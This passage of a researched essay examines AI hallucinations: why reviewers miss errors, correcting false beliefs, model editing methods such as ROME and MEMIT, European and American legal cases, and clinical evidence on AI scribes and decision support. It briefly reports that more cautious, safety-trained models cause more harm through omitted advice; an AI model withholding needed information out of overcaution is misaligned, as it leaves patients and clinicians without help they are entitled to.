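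Citations at least give readers something to check. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people in the three groups with AI replies said that their own reading of the linked sources had informed between 64% and 72% of their answers, but the logs recorded an opened link for only 31% to 35%. Some of the gap may come from people who read only the titles in the list of links. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

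This makes the faults that *HalluHard* found in citations more serious. A real document with a relevant title will satisfy someone who doesn't open it, whether or not it supports the claim. A broken link can be a more useful warning, because some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants began to doubt the AI when its links didn't work. As developers fix broken links, readers will lose that warning, while citations that work but don't support the text will remain just as hard to notice.

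### Why review gets weaker

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Students given an automatic aid that was usually right missed events it failed to report, which students without the aid mostly noticed. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

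When Kim, Liao and colleagues had participants answer medical questions, people without AI used their own web search for 93% of answers, but people with unhedged AI replies did so for only 19%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 65% to 33%. People with AI also took longer, at about two minutes per question compared with about a minute and a half for people without it.

Reviewers probably did better in these experiments than they would in practice, because half of the AI's answers were wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger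 evidence before they report a target.

Although checking text differs from searching pictures, a reviewer who has read 200 correct claims in a row has similar reasons to speed up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same worry about ordinary users, who might stop checking facts once AI becomes accurate enough.

Even when reviewers miss a larger share of errors because errors are rarer, the finished text can still contain fewer of them. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer checking 1,000 items would miss 35 errors if there were 500, but only 3 if there were 10. Prevention leaves more errors in the finished text only if the share that reviewers miss grows faster than the number of errors shrinks, which can happen if people stop checking altogether. If a system makes 50 errors per 1,000 claims and reviewers catch 80% of them, 10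 remain. If a better model makes only 20 errors but the reviewers stop reading, all 20 remain.

Automatic checks can help by raising the share of errors in the material that people review. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 5% of all the claims were false, compared with about 30% of the flagged ones. But automation bias may also lead reviewers to treat the unflagged claims as safe, even though 10 of them are false.

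Another remedy comes from airport security, where screening systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and shows how many each screener finds. A company could plant known errors among the claims its reviewers check and remove them before anyone else reads the text. It could then measure what share of errors its reviewers catch instead of assuming it. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches absurd dates may still miss a plausible criminal conviction attributed to the wrong man.

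### Correcting a belief that has already formed

A falsehood is harder to correct once someone has believed it. In the continued influence effect, people keep using a claim in their reasoning even though they remember its retraction. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had volunteers read short reports about a warehouse fire. The volunteers first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When the researchers asked about details such as the explosions or the smoke, many volunteers still drew on the paint and gas in their answers.

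A common explanation is that a retraction alone leaves a gap in readers' understanding of what happened. In the fire story, the only cause they know of is the withdrawn one. Readers relied on the paint and gas much less when Johnson and Seifert gave them another cause, arson.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that corrections removed most of a falsehood's influence. The remaining effect was small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05 in magnitude. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's existing views and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when they considered its source credible.

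If a check finds an error a few seconds after a chatbot answers, the chatbot can correct it immediately in the same conversation. A false search summary is harder to correct, because thousands of people may read it over several weeks and never come back to the page.

The wording of a correction also matters. Google removed its summary accusing Ashley MacIsaac but didn't replace it with a correct account. A notice explaining that the conviction belonged to another man with the same surname would have let readers connect what they remembered to someone else. A correction for Arve Hjalmar Holmen couldn't do this, because the murders ChatGPT attributed to him never happened. The nearest equivalent would be to explain that ChatGPT had answered a question about an unfamiliar name with a plausible story.

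Warnings given in advance also help a little. In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested two kinds of warning, given before people read a story containing a claim that was later retracted. A detailed explanation of how people keep relying on retracted information (the continued influence effect) reduced their reliance on the claim. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts before publishing them did less. A standing disclaimer under a chatbot's answers is much closer to the general reminder. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, though some people still used the retracted claim.

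## Whether a known error can be removed from the model

Correcting a reader's belief does not change the system that generated the falsehood. The wrong date of birth behind noyb's 2024 complaint is a good test of what a developer can do about a known error, because a person has only one date of birth. noyb did not name the public figure, but its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed that it was him, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

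In principle, a developer could try five repairs.

| Repair | What changes | What stays | How long it lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the output | The text users receive | The model, and any wording the filter misses | As long as the filter runs | Very low |
| Correct a document the model retrieves | Answers that draw on that document | Whatever the model generates without it | Until the document or the search results change | Low for whoever controls the document |
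| Edit the weights | A few of the model's internal matrices | Often, facts that follow from the edited one | Until the developer replaces the model | Minutes of computing, plus testing |
| Train the model further | Many or all of the weights | Often the same | Until the developer replaces the model | Hours or days of computing, plus testing |
| Retrain on corrected data | The whole model | The tendency to guess, and every copy of the old model | As long as the corrected data stay in use | Very high, unless a new training run is due anyway |

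### Filters and documents

OpenAI told Schrems that it couldn't correct the date. According to noyb, the company could block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him, so people asking about his lawsuits against Facebook would get nothing either. This loss of accurate information is the main drawback of filters. In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a block also affects everyone else with that name.

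A narrower filter could block only sentences that combine Schrems' name with a date of birth. It would allow sentences about his lawsuits, but it would miss a sentence that gave his age instead.

Correcting a document works well when the model made the error because it lacked information. If ChatGPT searches the web and finds the right date on Schrems' own page, it is less likely to guess. The correction takes little effort and works as soon as the search engine picks up the change. But it doesn't help products without search, or systems that combine correct documents wrongly, as with the two MacIsaacs.

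### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

A developer can edit a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by calculating a small change that should give the model a new answer to one question and leave its other answers unchanged. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in 2022. Newer methods have surpassed it, but many build on it.

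The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". They added random noise to the numbers representing the tower's name, so that the model no longer produced "Seattle", and then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring it in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back.

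They therefore treated a matrix W in one of those layers as a kind of lookup table. Its input is the activity for a name, a list of numbers called the key k. W turns the key into another list, the value Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers.

To change Schrems' date of birth, a developer would record the key for his name, averaged over several contexts (k\*). The next step is to adjust the value by trial and error until the model gives the right date, which yields a new value, v\*. ROME then replaces W with

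W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

Here C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Of all the changes that store the new pair exactly, this one disturbs the pairs already in the matrix the least. Its effect on any other key k is

W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = uᵀk / uᵀk\*

For Schrems' own key, s is 1 and the output is v\*. For an unrelated name, s should be close to 0. If s is 0.1 for a name, its output shifts by a tenth of the change meant for Schrems.

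The second formula explains much of how such edits behave. Most questions that contain Schrems' name give nearly the same key, so the model should still give the new date when a question is reworded. A question about "the founder of noyb" gives a different key, and the edit may not take effect. The model also uses the altered value for questions about Schrems that have nothing to do with his age. ROME includes a penalty to limit this side effect, but it cannot cover everything people might ask about him.

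MEMIT, which the same group published soon afterwards, stores thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it adds

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and those of R are the changes still needed in their values. C again represents ordinary text, now with an adjustable weight. MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, whereas ROME stores the new fact exactly. With a single fact, one layer makes s/(1 + s) of the required change, where s is now k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. If s is 4, the layer makes 80% of the change, and later layers make part of the rest. The researchers used MEMIT to store 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

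### Implied facts, rewording and damage

Changing Schrems' date of birth in a model should also change its answers about his age. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in 2023 and found that editing methods mostly failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In the same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models usually recalled the new fact but did badly on questions that combined it with another fact.

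An edit can also hide a fact without removing it. Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to get them back by rewording questions and by reading the model's intermediate layers. They recovered the deleted information up to 38% of the time.

Repeated edits damage the rest of the model. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another in 2024, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and other facts, then abruptly lost much of their ability. This matters to a company with a billion users, which would receive many requests for corrections.

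Even the basic success rates were too high. Researchers had usually tested edits by feeding the model the correct answer word by word. If the correct date was 3 April 1980, the test supplied "3 April" and gave the model credit for adding "1980". The test also stopped at the length of the correct answer, so it didn't count anything the model might have added after that. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this method with letting the model write its own answer. The figures below are for a small Llama 2 chat model and a set of question-and-answer edits called QAEdit.

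| Method | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Reworded question, usual test | Reworded question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (further training of one layer) | 100% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| MEND (a second network calculates the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |

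The conditions were favourable because the researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the original model, but ROME still failed on four in ten of the questions it was supposed to fix. Results vary with the type of fact. On CounterFact, an older collection of invented facts, ROME kept a success rate of 83.6% in the realistic test, but only 42.0% on reworded questions. No method in the table is nearly reliable enough to satisfy someone falsely accused of a crime.

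More recent work has focused on limiting the damage that edits do to the rest of the model. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, projects each change onto directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component. If Δ is the change, P the projection and k an ordinary key, then Pk is close to zero, so adding ΔP to the matrix hardly alters the output for k. This lets a developer make many more edits before the model deteriorates, but it does not by itself make the model infer an age from a new date.

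Editing also needs a true statement to replace the false one. That is easier to supply for Schrems than for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing his sons. Holmen isn't a public figure, and the right answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is that the model has no information about him. A developer would have to edit the weights to make the model decline to answer, and nobody would know to ask for that edit until the model had invented a story.

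### Further training and retraining

Further training on examples with the right date changes more of the model than an edit does. FT-M, in the table above, is a simple version of this, and it did at least as well as the specialised methods on QAEdit. On another collection, ZsRE, it did worse than ROME in the realistic test (56.2% against 74.1%). Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that a model learned unfamiliar facts slowly in further training, and that once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously got right.

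Retraining from the beginning removes an error only if the error came from the data. noyb's account suggests that ChatGPT was guessing Schrems' birthday, and the false story about Holmen probably had no false source to delete. A retrained model would get Schrems' birthday right only if the corrected data contained it, probably several times. Otherwise, it would have to decline to answer. Retraining also wouldn't change the copies of an older open model that people had already downloaded.

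Developers train new models regularly and can leave out a person's data at little extra cost, so the expense of retraining matters less than it seems. The DPC (2026), Ireland's data protection commission, recorded such a promise in a settlement between an AI company and someone who objected to its use of their data. The company had searched its training data for the person's email address and did not find it. It agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account, but it did not agree to change its existing models.

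### The right to accurate data

European law provides a practical test of the objection that managing errors leaves them in place, because it entitles people to accurate data about themselves. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate given the purpose for which it uses them. Under Article 16, people can demand that it correct inaccurate data about them.

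Whether this right extends to a model's weights is disputed. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data, so people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If Hamburg's commissioner is right, a reliable filter could satisfy the law. If a model's weights do contain personal data, Schrems has a stronger claim to a change in the model, though the developer could argue that retraining it to correct one birthday goes beyond "every reasonable step".

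Regulators have been less divided about disclaimers. A task force of the same board wrote in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle.

noyb's complaint on behalf of Schrems asked Austria's regulator to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy and to enforce his right to see his data, as well as to impose a fine. OpenAI argued that factual accuracy in language models was still a matter of active research.

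Holmen's complaint requests a more specific repair. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output. Fine-tuning is further training, which the evidence above suggests is an unreliable way to correct a single fact. A regulator could instead order the result and let OpenAI choose the method. OpenAI would then have to show that the accusation no longer appeared when questions were reworded or web search was switched off.

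Both complaints have moved slowly. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the 2024 case, the Austrian regulator tried conciliation, then decided it did not have sole jurisdiction. The complaint went to a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's DPC in January 2025 and was still pending late that year. In Holmen's case, noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was too small to decide anything important, so Norway could act alone. But the DPC had become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

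Italy's regulator took the strongest action. It temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly over inaccurate answers, and later fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches of the GDPR. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reported that the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

### Disclaimers and notice in American courts

In the United States, people falsely accused by a chatbot have turned to defamation law. A defamation claim depends mainly on whether a reader would take the statement as fact and how careful the publisher was.

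The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that involved a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026) stresses in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three reasons, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

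One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up. AEI adds that ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. He established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters argued that releasing a program known to hallucinate was itself negligent. The court replied that this reasoning would make the company liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage, and could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

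The facts don't support a general rule that such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Goldman, a critic of the lawsuit, observes that under such a rule, cases of this kind would fail. Riehl was unusually well informed, received specific warnings and didn't believe the story, whereas the people who cancelled MacIsaac's concert believed what they read.

A second American case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, concerns what happens after a company knows about its errors. Adams (2026), a judge in Delaware, summarised the complaint, in which the activist Robert Starbuck says he alerted Google in December 2023 to falsehoods from its chatbot Bard. A Google employee corresponded with him and wrote two months later that she had tried to help without success. Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The complaint lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools between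 14 August and 17 October.

Four of the entries on the list are claims that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and a filter or an edit might have stopped those. Most of the others are separate inventions, such as the abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist or a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Removing one accusation would not have stopped the system from making up another. If the allegations are accurate, the problem was how the tools answered questions about Starbuck in general, and only abstention or reliable documents would have fixed it.

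Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not shown facts pointing to "actual malice". This standard applies to public figures and requires that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams refused on 24 July 2026. The decision only lets the case go ahead, because the court had to assume at that stage that Starbuck's allegations were true. Google mentioned a disclaimer, but the court has not decided how much weight to give it. Starbuck's repeated notices could make his case stronger than Walters', because a company that has received a specific complaint has a harder time saying it didn't know about the problem.

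### The Munich judgment

The German decision goes furthest towards the critics' position. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) issued an injunction against Google over AI summaries about two publishing companies. When someone typed the name of one publisher's online shop, Google suggested "scam" as a search term. The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious invoices. Google's system had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

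Nobody could have fixed this error by correcting the document. The court reasoned that the publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because it had never made the accusation, so they would have no adequate protection if Google wasn't responsible for the summary. It therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement and refused Google the legal protection that search engines have for links to other people's pages.

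Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that publishers normally aren't freed from liability just because readers could disprove a statement with further research. A newspaper, for example, can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article is accurate. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Walters lost partly because one reader had good reason to doubt the answer, whereas the Munich court considered how an ordinary user would understand it and found no warning in the text.

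The court also thought Google could detect errors without contacting anyone, at least after a complaint, by comparing a summary with its source pages. The publishers complained by email on 2 February and then, at Google's request, through an online form. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

By the time of the judgment, Google had replaced the summary with an explanation that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious business. MacIsaac got no such explanation. Google argued there was no longer any risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would display the old claims again, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

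Each breach of the injunction can now cost Google up to €250,000. The court rejected a few of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that the company intended to appeal.

The injunction bans the statements but lets Google choose how to prevent them. Google could probably comply by using a filter to block summaries for these searches, even if the same system still confused the companies when answering other questions. Individuals might be able to ask for more under the GDPR, but the Munich court could not apply it in this case because it protects only natural persons.

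## Evidence from medicine

Doctors should be among the best people at checking AI output, because they know the subject and are responsible for the result, but they are short of time. AI scribes transcribe a consultation and draft a note for the patient's file, which the doctor reviews and signs. Decision-support tools suggest diagnoses and treatments. A doctor can check a drafted note against a fresh memory of the visit, but checking a suggested diagnosis means working through the case again.

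### Error rates in clinical notes

Reported hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers. The lowest figure matches the rate Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, testing 18 combinations of instructions and workflow on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every note for sentences the transcript didn't support, and every transcript for relevant statements missing from the note. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

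| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17% of errors) |

In the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations, at about two for every three notes compared with one for every five. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm because a larger share of them were major. That is true of any single error, but it doesn't account for the greater number of major omissions.

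The instructions made a large difference.

| Version (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| New template with detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed fields for each of the patient's problems, with style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |
| Extract the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The style rules told the model, for example, to record whether the patient had drug allergies and which symptoms the patient did not have. Extracting the facts first made the results worse, even though it seems like a safeguard. That version produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations, so the average hallucination rate of 1.47% does not reliably indicate the rate for any particular product.

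The version with fixed fields averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2 omissions per note. An earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite found about 1 error and 4 omissions per note in notes written by people. However, Asgari and colleagues refined the instructions on the same small set of mock consultations they used for scoring, so error rates on new consultations would probably be higher.

Clinicians did better than AI scribes in a test that started from audio instead of text. According to University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Raters who didn't know which notes were written by AI scored the human ones higher for all five visits. The recordings were difficult, since two involved speakers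 with accents, one was noisy, and one took place with both people masked, according to NEJM Clinician. The clinicians also wrote from recordings rather than in a busy clinic, which probably improved their notes.

Some errors in live use are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. It also once drafted "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their history of cancer. A hurried reader could easily miss the second error because the sentence would be normal in a medical record.

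### Why omissions escape checks

Checking a note for false statements means looking for evidence that supports each sentence in it. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, there is no sentence to check, and everything in the note can still be true. To find the omission, someone has to go through the transcript and check whether each relevant statement appears in the note. For the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study, this meant reading nearly four times as many sentences and judging whether each one was relevant, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

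Even a complete comparison of a note with the transcript will miss information that the transcript lacks. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with an interpreter. Of nine things the interpreter left out, six were also missing from one scribe's notes and seven from the other's. In these cases, the notes repeated the interpreter's incomplete account of what the patient said.

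To check medical advice, someone has to list what good advice would contain, because there is no transcript to compare it with. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) provides such lists for 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how far their benefit outweighed their harm. Depending on the AI system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out something the patient needed.

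Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. Abstention is a safe response to a question about a stranger's birthday, but it can be dangerous when a patient needs treatment. (A doctor whose tool declines to answer can still treat the patient, so the 37% overstates the danger of a cautious tool.)

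Cautious training may reduce harm from wrong statements but increase harm from omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on both kinds of harm, and all six scored worse on omissions. The researchers had ranked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus in advance as the most safety-trained. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for wrong statements and 1.13 for omissions, while Claude Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. A language model graded the responses, and points on the two scales may not be equivalent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

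### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence from live use comes from 16 clinics run by Penda Health around Nairobi. Most of their staff are clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024, staff could press a button to get GPT-4o's comments on a case. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that local physicians reviewed 1,469 of these cases and found hallucinations in 3.4%, such as reading "FGC" ("fair general condition") as "female genital circumcision". They found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%, which suggests that much of the risk came from poor advice rather than invented facts.

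Clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This gap may reflect how adoption was counted rather than a preference for bad advice. In a later audit of the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of all cases, and changing nothing would count as following harmful advice of this kind but as ignoring good advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result of the advice.

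The same group then ran a randomized trial at Penda Health with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In a reversal of the usual roles, the model checked the clinicians' work. The tool now ran automatically and raised a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful.

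Experts reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. But they considered the clinicians' responses justified in only 28% of cases. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, yet treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Failures were rare in both groups, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

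Wu and colleagues gave six cases each to 101 American doctors, some of whom had access to GPT-5.4. Those with access did better than those without, but worse than many AI systems working alone, because they often left out valuable recommendations that the model had made. If they had included these, the combined answers would have beaten both the doctors and the AI.

### Physicians given wrong advice

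Other experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the one with the largest losses in accuracy, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
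|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts lost nearly half of their accuracy.

In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, training physicians about AI evidently didn't make them immune to errors in its suggestions. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group. In their 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported average scores of 73% for this group and 85% for the group with sound suggestions, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

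Warnings about specific cases helped physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

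That is about half the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians got both warnings together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light seems more useful, because it shows which cases to check. It also did not rely on the model that wrote the answer, unlike the uncertainty displays that failed to help lay readers.

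The form of an AI model's explanation can also affect how often doctors accept its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. Some saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, others a list of five possible diagnoses, and others a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who read the reasoning gave the same diagnosis in about 30% of cases, compared with 63% to 80% for those who read the list. Those who read the reasoning were also 12 percentage points more accurate overall than radiologists without AI. Experts can probably use the reasoning to find the step that went wrong.

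Doctors who give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that doctors are especially likely to miss conditions with subtle or unusual symptoms, such as a blood clot in the lung. If a model also misses one of these conditions, a human reviewer may not catch the error.

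### Whisper and the missing recordings

Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. In 2024 Allison Koenecke, Mona Sloane and colleagues ran more than 13,000 short audio clips through it and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. They considered 38% of these inventions harmful. One was a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". The rate was higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech has longer pauses. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* points out that at 1% per segment, a transcript of 100 segments has only a 37% chance of containing no inventions.

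In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based transcription tool made by Nabla (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Nabla erased the original audio "for data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

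Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress hallucinations. Its system also splits each note into facts and has a language model check them against the transcript and information about the patient. Clinicians review the note soon after the visit. They can keep a recording if their employer allows it and the patient consents, but Nabla argued that storing every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

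The privacy concern is reasonable, but the automatic check can miss errors made during transcription. If the transcription step invents a drug, the transcript supports the false statement in the note, so the check may well pass it. Only the recording or someone's memory can expose the error. A doctor who reads the note an hour later may remember that they never mentioned the drug, but memory is much less useful if the patient disputes the note six months later. Nabla also wrote that its users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. That is weak evidence when users have no recording to compare with the note, and the company gave no measured error rate.

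*Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that a few of Whisper's attention heads, components that select which information to use, caused most of the invented text in transcripts of audio without speech. Retraining those heads removed more than 80% of these errors with almost no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran. For the large version of Whisper, this cut the share of clips without speech that produced invented text from 87% to 27%.

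These repairs don't reach the copies already in use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reported in September that Whisper still produces sentences when the audio contains no speech. It adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault could spread. But one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than the original on long recordings, according to a finding cited in *Calm-Whisper*. Koenecke and colleagues considered the problem specific to OpenAI at the time, which suggests that hospitals could have avoided much of it by choosing a different product.

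### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators ask for a mix of prevention, human review and monitoring, in proportions that depend on the country and on whether a product counts as a medical device.

| | Before release | Human review | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review of higher-risk software devices | Decision support can escape device rules only if doctors can review the basis for its advice | Device makers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
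| England, NHS guidance on AI scribes (2025) | Assessment of hazards, and device registration for tools that summarise | Clinicians check the output before they approve it | Health organisations monitor performance and errors |
| European Union, AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality and stated accuracy | People can oversee and override the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Makers collect and analyse performance data |

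The AI Act's duties for medical devices had not taken effect by late 2026, though older EU law already requires device makers to monitor their products. In the United States, companies generally sell AI scribes as administrative tools outside the FDA's device rules.

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of hallucinations or omissions, or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The American exemption assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. Many of the physicians in the trials had that opportunity and still accepted wrong advice.

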